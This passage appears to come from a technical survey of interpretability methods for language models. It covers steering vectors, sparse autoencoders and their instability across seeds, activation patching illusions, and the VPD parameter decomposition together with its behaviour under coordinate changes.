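The simplest method needs pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest, for example one that calls for a formal reply and one that calls for a casual reply. Write $h(x)$ for the residual stream at a chosen layer, usually at the last token of prompt $x$. The difference-in-means direction is

$$v = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-) \big],$$

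where $x_i^+$ has the property and $x_i^-$ lacks it. Adding $\alpha v$ to the stream while the model runs then steers the model toward the property.

Suppose we rotate the residual stream by a matrix $Q$ and adjust the weights so that the network computes the same function. Every activation $h$ becomes $Qh$, so the same prompts now give the direction $Qv$, and steering gives

$$Qh + \alpha\, Qv = Q(h + \alpha v).$$

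The adjusted later layers process $Q(h + \alpha v)$ exactly as the original layers processed $h + \alpha v$, so the steered outputs are identical and the method is equivariant. The entries of $v$ change, however, so we can't conclude anything from its 300th entry being the largest.

This calculation never uses the fact that $Q$ is a rotation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, carry it out for any invertible matrix $A$. Other common steps are less robust, because they rely on lengths and angles:

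| Step | Survives a rotation | Survives any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | yes | yes |
| Adding a vector to the activations | yes | yes |
| Length of a vector | yes | no |
| Cosine similarity of two directions | yes | no |
| Principal components | yes | no |
| Ablating a direction, or patching along it | yes | no |
| Squared reconstruction error | yes | no |

Stretching the second axis threefold turns the perpendicular directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, and their cosine similarity falls from 0 to $-0.8$. The stretch can also change the first principal component, which is the direction of greatest variance. If the activations' first principal component was the first axis, with a variance of 4, and the variance along the second axis was 1, the stretch raises the second variance to 9 and the second axis becomes the first principal component.

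This matters inside an attention head, as it did for the keys that KeyDiff compares, but not in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, where only rotations are possible. A difference in means avoids this problem in both places.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

Difference in means finds one direction for a property that the analyst already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the directions without being told what to look for. It consists of an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of mostly zeros, and a decoder, which rebuilds $h$ from that list:

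$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and a larger $\lambda$ forces more of them to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training usually holds these columns to length 1, since the SAE could otherwise shrink $z$ and enlarge the columns to avoid the penalty. The popular TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

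A transcoder has the same form, but its target is the output of an MLP instead of its own input:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert \text{MLP}(h) - (W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

An SAE describes what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder replaces a step of the computation. Fixed weights connect a transcoder's input directions to its output directions, which makes transcoders convenient for tracing circuits.

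Rotating the stream leaves the loss of an SAE unchanged if we replace $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}} Q^\top$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $Q W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ with $Q b_{\text{dec}}$. The SAEs with the lowest loss therefore rotate with the stream. A given training run may not reach the rotated version of the same SAE, because the loss has many local optima and researchers commonly train SAEs with Adam, whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

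### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed. Latents have no inherent order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

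Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model, had about 33,000 latents each and shared 42 percent of them. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia activations, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

A threshold of 0.7 is strict. It corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular, so a latent can miss the threshold and still resemble its partner. But the similarities fell into two separate clusters, so the result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. The type of SAE matters more. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90 percent of latents shared, using smaller SAEs with the penalty on $\lVert z \rVert_1$, and Paulo and Belrose confirm that SAEs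 with this penalty are more stable than TopK SAEs. They also found that overlap shrank with larger dictionaries and grew with longer training.

Latents without a counterpart in the other SAE are often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict well where the latent was active. The latent's closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A clear description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that another training run would produce it.

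One can also match latents by their effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating each latent in a matched pair changes the output in the same way. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Missing features and composite ones

Even if every seed gave the same latents, someone would still have to choose the number of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with separate techniques.

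The first, stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An inserted latent improves the reconstruction if it carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and worsens it if the smaller SAE already represents that information, which is then counted twice. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with SAEs of 768 and 1,536 latents. Latents with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was incomplete because it missed this feature.

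However, a larger dictionary can lack basic properties that a smaller one contains, because an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by learning combinations of them instead. Six latents are enough to describe shapes in three colors and three forms, but each shape then needs two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", each shape needs only one.

To look for latents that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE approximated each direction using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. Those for the Albert Einstein direction included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time. But the meta-SAE explained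 only 55 percent of the variance of the directions. The Einstein latent is partly a combination of simpler ones, but these results don't show how much of the rest is specific to Einstein.

### Subspaces that recur when features do not

Two SAEs could disagree because one missed something, or because they describe the same region of activation space with different sets of directions. To tell these cases apart, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different random seed. For every feature, they counted how many other SAEs contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About half the features had a match in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent had a match in at most 5 percent.

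Removing the unstable features, those that rarely came back, damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features because those are active less often. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 percent of unstable features, compared with 11 percent of stable ones.

Taken together, the unstable features of one SAE still occupied much the same subspace as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained on these activations found the other 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the data determine the plane, but many different sets of directions within it can rebuild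 the same points.

In GPT-2, the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. The unstable features' effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they really use, was about 60 percent of the stream's dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable features. Knowing that a feature lies in a subspace that large hardly narrows down its location. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

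The best evidence that the stable features are real comes from a control experiment with SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Stable features almost vanished, although many of the latents still received high interpretability scores. More training on the real model reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8 percent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

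### When a dictionary would be unique

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that stable directions aren't enough. Two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still describe an activation differently. Suppose the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$, and an SAE may use two directions at a time. The activation $(2, 1)$ is then

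$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0, 1) \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1\,(1, 0) + 1.41\,(0.71, 0.71).$$

Both are exact and equally sparse, but they give different answers about which features are present.

The trouble in this example is the large overlap between the diagonal and the other two directions. Nelson and colleagues prove that both the dictionary and the codes $z$ are nearly unique, up to order and sign, if the reconstruction is accurate, the data are varied enough, and combinations of directions that actually occur are close to perpendicular. Formally, the last condition is

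$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert D z \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for a small $\delta$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $z$ uses only directions that are active on one or the other of two inputs. They then changed the SAE to fit the theory, by allowing negative values in $z$, penalizing overlap between directions, and giving the encoder several steps to find the best code.

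After matching the latents of two runs, they measured how far the sets of active latents agreed, as the share of latents active in either run that were active in both:

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Encoder with several steps added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

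With all three changes, the SAE was almost perfectly stable on artificial data but less stable than plain TopK on a real language model, at least by this measure. The sizes of its codes agreed better than TopK's did. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower stability to the optimization, because the final version also had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia. Alternatively, real activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions the way the artificial ones are, in which case no training method would recover a unique dictionary.

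A cruder fix is to penalize the size of the SAE's weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used this penalty to raise the share of surviving features that recur across seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. The success rate of steering with these features doubled, but only from 6.3 to 13.0 percent. The penalty also left about nine in ten latents dead, and they suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have had a similar effect.

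### Steering vectors that outputs cannot tell apart

A difference in means involves no random seed, so the same prompts always give the same vector. One can still ask whether it is the direction the model itself uses for the property. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a successful steering experiment can't establish this. Write $o$ for the model's output scores and $J$ for the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of these scores with respect to the activation $h$. For small $\alpha$,

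$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v .$$

If $v_0$ lies in the null space of $J$, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ doesn't change its effect. The outputs therefore determine $Jv$ but not $v$. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so adding either $(0, 0, 1)$ or $(5, 0, 1)$ to the hidden layer raises the output by 1.

The algebra is sound, but how much freedom it leaves in a language model is less clear. There are far more output scores than entries in $h$, so $J$ need not have an exact null space. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ would have to be harmless for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier evidence that such Jacobians have low effective rank, which would make many directions nearly harmless.

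The experiments tested five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using steering vectors computed from 50 pairs of prompts. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the outputs. The scores with the original and altered vectors differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Researchers conventionally treat differences below 0.2 as negligible.

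This doesn't show that the added vectors lay in a null space. A vector of length 1 may be too small to matter next to the steering vector. When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's output scores by 41 to 118 units, compared with 44 to 113 for steering. This effect was about 0.7 times that of replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length, which they count as support. But the distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is $\sqrt2$ times that length, so geometry alone predicts a factor of 0.71. In Llama the factor was between 0.47 and 0.68, so a real effect is more plausible there.

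Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the size of the null space from the variation in activations over 200 prompts. This variation shows which directions the activations vary along, but not which directions later layers respond to. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can also span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't checked the estimate against the Jacobian.

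In another test, they replaced the difference in means with the first principal component. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were more than 120 degrees apart but gave similar scores. This comparison has no unsteered baseline, so we can't tell whether many directions steer sentiment equally well or neither vector changed it much. The experiments therefore don't establish the extent of non-identifiability. It still follows logically that outputs alone can't determine a unique direction wherever a null space exists.

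### What a steered model computes from

A steering vector might write a value that later layers use, or it might just push the model toward certain answers. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked for a task in which these two effects have different consequences. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed this bit within a 16-dimensional subspace of the model's activations at one token, without changing the written text.

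If the activation holds the state, the model should apply the next move to the edited bit. It did so in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent after edits of the same rank in random subspaces. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A subspace can therefore be a location with a value that the model reads and updates. One dimension was enough under the first set of rules and two under the second. The route from the edited bit to the next state was not always as localized. Under the first set of rules, blocking one attention connection removed 94 percent of the effect, but under the second no single component accounted for more than 24 percent.

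They compared this with function vectors, which are common steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. In the same state-tracking model, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64 percent of cases, but at most 13 percent of its squared length lay in the subspace that holds the bit.

For ordinary language tasks, they worked with prompts whose examples were shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task. In a Qwen model the task was putting verbs into the past tense, and in a Llama model it was translating English into Spanish. As a reference, they replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the unshuffled prompt, in the chosen layer and every later one:

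| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the activation from the unshuffled prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the change the task itself produces at that point in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Other structured vectors of that length worked at least as well in Qwen, while in Llama only the correct vector had much effect. Steering worked in both models by making a much larger change than the task does, so its success is weak evidence of how they represent the task at that point.

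Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well, and edited only the last token. The models may represent the task at other positions or across several layers. Their positive result comes from models trained to write out the state, which probably makes the state unusually easy to find.

### Patching along a direction the model does not use

The two halves of a misleading direction in the three-unit network were a hidden unit with no connection to the output and one that is normally silent. In a real MLP there is plenty of room for such pairs. The matrix $W_2$ in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. When we patch along a unit vector $v$ from a run with hidden activations $h_A$ into a run with $h_B$, the layer's output (leaving out the bias) becomes

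$$W_2 h_B + \big(v^\top (h_A - h_B)\big)\, W_2 v .$$

This effect requires both parts of $v$. The part in the null space can supply the number in parentheses, because activations along it may vary a great deal between the two runs. The rest of $v$ supplies $W_2 v$, even if activations normally don't vary along it at all.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, then mention John again as he gives something away, and stop just before the recipient's name. GPT-2 should supply "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name was listed first or second, while the MLP in layer 8 seemed to play no part. Makelov and colleagues searched for this position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction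 along which patching changes the answer as intended. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS among the methods that first assume an algorithm and then look for subspaces that could hold its variables.

The measure was the percentage of the right name's lead over the wrong name that each patch removed. A score above 100 percent means the wrong name was ahead on average after the patch.

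| Patch in layer 8 | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 128% | 63% |

Patching the direction in the MLP has an effect that patching the whole MLP lacks, and most of that effect disappears when the part of the direction that can't affect the output is removed. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch created a new pathway instead of finding an existing one. They consider it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts would contain two copies of the signal that normally cancel, though this is possible in principle. The direction in the residual stream passes the same test.

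In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in the next matrix's null space, the directions it maps to zero, and that a faithful direction may have a component there too. Their example is the unit $h_3$ of the three-unit network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. With its null-space component removed, the output is only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject $h_3$.

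This counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues keeping the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading diagonal then also gives 5, so the test accepts both. This happens because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output, and any vector lies along it once its null-space part is removed. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

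Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence from GPT-2 are stronger. To them, a patch that flips 4 percent of the answers in a task the model usually gets right is a failed search, and nobody following their usual practice would have reported it as a discovery. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so a patch that removes half the lead is significant even if it flips few answers. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and never tested it on others.

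Both groups found the same direction in the residual stream after layer 8. Wu and colleagues also found evidence that it was worth looking beyond individual attention heads. No direction learned within a single head of that layer flipped any answers, while one learned across the layer's whole attention output flipped about 48 percent. The two groups disagree about how much a successful patch proves. Testing on new examples, as Wu and colleagues recommend, guards against directions that fit only the training pairs, but a patch could still work on new examples by activating a normally silent pathway. Ruling that out requires the further checks that Makelov and colleagues propose, such as comparing the patch's effect with that of patching the whole component.

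### Useful without being unique

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this. Paulo and Belrose describe SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Venkatesh and Kurapath agree that steering works but criticize what people infer from it.

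This defense is convincing when the result can be checked directly. If a steering vector makes replies to new prompts more formal without bad side effects, it doesn't matter that another vector would have done the same. Likewise, two equally accurate detectors for one fixed model may use different directions. A feature that suggests a hypothesis is also useful for exploration, even if another seed would have led to a different hypothesis.

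The defense fails for claims about everything a model contains. Over a third of the latents in one SAE are missing from eight others, so finding no feature for deception in a single dictionary proves very little. This weakens the hope, which Paulo and Belrose recall, that a full list of features would let researchers verify that a model will never lie. The defense also fails for claims that a model computes with a particular direction, since steering and patching can both succeed even if the model doesn't. Shih and colleagues met this higher standard when they edited a bit, because they knew the rule for updating the state and could check that the model applied it to the new value, but nobody has such a rule for honesty or refusal.

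## The case for parameter components not tied to coordinates

A direction in activation space can show what a layer represents, but not which weights produced that representation or which later weights act on it. Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights. It treats each mechanism as a direction in parameter space rather than a list of coordinates, and splits the network's weights into parameter components. Only a few of these components should be needed to process any one input.

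### More parts than dimensions

The toy network with three features in a plane shows what such a split looks like. Its matrix $W$ has the columns $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, so

$$W = w_1 e_1^\top + w_2 e_2^\top + w_3 e_3^\top ,$$

where $e_i$ picks feature $i$ out of the input. Each term is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes one direction. If only feature 1 is active, the other two terms contribute nothing, and we can delete all or part of them without changing the output.

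The readout matrix $W^\top$ splits in the same way, into terms $e_i w_i^\top$. This time the unused terms contribute, but the ReLU removes their effect. When $h = w_1$, for example, the second term adds $-0.5$ to readout 2, or $-0.25$ if we delete half of it, and the ReLU turns either number into zero. An input with one active feature therefore needs only one term of each matrix. If we split the matrices along the two coordinates of the plane instead, features 2 and 3 each need both parts.

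A single weight is also a rank-one matrix, and so are a neuron's incoming weights. The method could therefore still yield coordinates as the right parts, without anyone assuming them from the start.

### From APD to VPD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). The method aims to split a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for each input. APD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but each component had as many parameters as the whole network. The analyst also had to choose in advance how many components an input could use, and APD selected them with gradient-based attributions, which often misjudge importance.

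*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large components with rank-one matrices. Its method, SPD, learns to estimate which of these matrices are necessary for a given input and checks the estimate with random ablations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to attention and recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer that copies an earlier token. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. It was the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model.

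### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each $U_c V_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. Given an activation $h$, it computes the number $V_c^\top h$ and outputs $U_c$ scaled by that number. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum equal the matrix exactly. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, as in the triangle.

A second neural network, trained along with the subcomponents, takes the model's activations and estimates a causal importance $g_c$ for every subcomponent at every token. A value of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent there without affecting the output, and a value of 1 means that it has to stay. To test these estimates, VPD runs the model with altered matrices

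$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c ,$$

where each $r_c$ lies between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ keeps its full strength. One with $g_c = 0$ can have any strength from zero to full, and so can the remainder.

Deleting everything with zero importance at once would be too lenient a test, though an easier one. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and $-3$ to the same score. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one shifts the score by 3, so VPD's test counts both as important. A lookup table with a separate invented component for each training text would also pass the lenient test, despite having nothing to do with how the model computes. It would fail VPD's test because the components for other texts would be partly active and would spoil the output.

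Nobody can try every combination of strengths, so VPD draws some at random and finds others with an optimizer that adjusts the $r_c$ to make the output as wrong as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random draws alone, this optimizer could find strengths that made the output worse than random guessing.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal L = \beta_1 \mathcal L_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 \mathcal L_{\text{stoch}} + \beta_3 \mathcal L_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4 \mathcal L_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5 \mathcal L_{\Delta} .$$

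The first two terms use the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal.

| Term | What it penalizes | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ | divergence from the original output under the most damaging strengths | unimportant subcomponents should be removable in any combination |
| $\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}$ | the same divergence under random strengths | keeps training from stalling early or neglecting ordinary ablations |
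| $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$ | $\sum_c g_c^{\,p}$, averaged over tokens | otherwise every subcomponent could have an importance of 1 |
| $\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}$ | frequent use, slightly more than in proportion | separates unrelated mechanisms that share a subcomponent |
| $\mathcal L_{\Delta}$ | the squared entries of $\Delta$ | keeps mechanisms out of the remainder |

The frequency term is needed because the sum of two rank-one matrices sometimes also has rank one. One subcomponent could then serve two unrelated mechanisms, and separating them would not reduce $\mathcal L_{\text{imp}}$. If $s$ is the number of tokens in a batch at which a subcomponent is fully important, its frequency penalty is proportional to $s \log_2(1 + s)$. This expression is 666 for a subcomponent important at 100 tokens but totals 567 for two that are important at 50 tokens each, so the penalty is lower when the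 mechanisms are separated.

### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a text collection called the Pile. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but did not decompose the token embeddings. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning that their average causal importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 subcomponents had a causal importance above zero at each position in the text, about 2 percent of those alive.

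They then measured how well the model predicts text without the remainder and with various sets of subcomponents. The last column gives the fraction of its training after which the original model had the same loss:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random strengths, as in $\mathcal L_{\text{stoch}}$ | 2.84 | 27% |
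| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows that the subcomponents marked as important perform only as well as a much less trained model, even though the losses look close. This is still a good result for the field. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that recovered 10 percent by the same measure when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, although such comparisons are rough.

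The decomposition is less robust to ablations chosen to do damage. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging ablation strengths, the divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore destroy the output.

Perfect robustness isn't a sensible goal either, because of superposition. If 1,000 unused mechanisms each add 0.01 or $-0.01$ of noise to a score, their total is usually about 0.3 in either direction. A search that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, although the model wasn't using any of them. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this effect in their evaluation by making the search use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts, so the strengths can't be tailored to the noise in one text. They admit they don't know how much robustness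 is enough.

Their study of closing brackets shows why the stricter test matters. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.55. Fourteen subcomponents were enough to predict ">" correctly when everything else was deleted, but they failed completely when the search could choose the strengths of the others. For the same bracket two tokens earlier, just after "u", a circuit found with the stricter test had 162 subcomponents. Drori's objection to small circuits in weight-sparse models therefore also applies to parameter components if the search for a circuit only deletes everything outside it.

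### Where the advantage over transcoders disappears

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once and measuring the increase in loss. VPD increased the loss less for the same number of active parts, under all three ways they counted parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match the output of each layer.

VPD lost this advantage when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. Transcoders with 16 active latents per layer then raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders had received clean inputs, computed by the original model, in both training and testing. When each layer instead received the errors of the replacements before it, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under every condition.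 The transcoders had apparently learned to work under one set of conditions. VPD's subcomponents are pieces of the original matrices and work much the same under all the conditions.

VPD also seems to avoid splitting one mechanism into ever narrower ones. It kept between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents in use when the number available ranged from half to four times the original, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew with the dictionary. In a second comparison, only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57 percent of latents for a pair of transcoders. This result is less convincing because VPD's subcomponents generally match poorly between runs, so few of them could have had two close matches even if splitting had occurred.

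### Does the decomposition depend on coordinates?

The linear function-preserving changes replace a matrix $W$ with $A W B^{-1}$, where the matrix's inputs change from $h$ to $Bh$ and its outputs from $y$ to $Ay$. This covers rotating the residual stream, changing the axes inside a head, and reordering or rescaling neurons. How VPD responds follows from its definitions, so this is a derivation and not an experimental result. Each subcomponent becomes

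$$A\, U_c V_c^\top B^{-1} = (A U_c)(B^{-\top} V_c)^\top ,$$

which still has rank one. It also reads the same number as before, because $(B^{-\top} V_c)^\top B h = V_c^\top h$. The strengths $m_c$ are single numbers, so they commute with the change:

$$\sum_c m_c\, (A U_c)(B^{-\top} V_c)^\top = A \Big( \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top \Big) B^{-1} .$$

Partly ablating the network and then changing its coordinates gives the same result as changing the coordinates first. The coordinate change preserves the outputs of every network with this architecture, including ablated ones, so both reconstruction losses stay the same. The importance and frequency terms depend only on the causal importances. Deleting a single weight is different, because a rotation turns that deletion into a change to many weights.

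The penalty on the remainder does depend on coordinates. It is a Frobenius penalty, a sum of squared entries, so it stays the same only if $A$ and $B$ are rotations or reflections. Suppose the remainders of a head's query and key matrices each have squared entries that sum to 1. Multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 doesn't change what the model computes, but it raises the total penalty from 2 to 100.01.

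This wouldn't matter if the remainder were zero, but training only brings it close to zero. At the end of the main run, its average squared entry was 0.0000024. The loss multiplies that average by a coefficient of ten million, so the remainder contributed 24.0 to a total loss of 24.6. However, a term can be large without having much effect on the subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that the coefficient's exact value mattered little.

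The causal importances must also stay the same when the coordinates change. In SPD they stay exactly the same, because the small network that estimates a subcomponent's importance takes only the number $V_c^\top h$ as input. VPD uses one large transformer, which takes the inputs of all 24 matrices, divides each by its root mean square, and multiplies them by a learned matrix. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the root mean square, and the learned matrix can undo the rotation. Changing the coordinates of the queries and keys doesn't change this transformer's inputs, since no weight matrix takes queries or keys as input.

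Stretching a head's value vectors does affect it, through the inputs to the output matrix. The stretch changes the root mean square of those inputs by a factor that varies from token to token, and no fixed matrix can undo that exactly.

VPD's objective is therefore equivariant under rotations of the residual stream, but only approximately equivariant under changes that stretch the axes inside a head. As with sparse autoencoders, a training run may still not find the transformed solution, because Bushnaq and colleagues train with AdamW, whose steps depend on the choice of axes.

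### Mechanisms that cross attention heads

Every function-preserving change leaves attention heads intact, but a mechanism can still span several heads. VPD decomposes the query matrices of a layer's heads together, so one subcomponent can contribute to the queries of all of them. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active at more than 96 percent of positions, and together they direct attention to recent tokens. One head attends to recent tokens most strongly, but others do too. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this was the only query subcomponent in the layer whose ablation greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

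They also show that query and key subcomponents have sizable weights in every head. This is weaker evidence, as they note, and the symmetries give another reason for caution. Scaling up the queries of one head and scaling down its keys changes how a subcomponent's size is distributed over the heads. A better measure is the product

$$(U_{Q,c}^{h})^\top R(\tau)\, U_{K,c'}^{h} ,$$

which gives the strength with which query subcomponent $c$ and key subcomponent $c'$ interact in head $h$ at distance $\tau$. The change of axes cancels in this product, just as it does in the attention score. For the pair that directs attention to recent tokens, the interaction is strong at short distances in several heads.

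### How well decompositions agree across seeds

Equivariance only guarantees that a decomposition moves with the model. It doesn't make the decomposition unique. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five random seeds and measured the cosine similarity between each part and its closest counterpart in another run:

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD read vectors $V_c$ | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors $U_c$ | 0.48 |
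| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |
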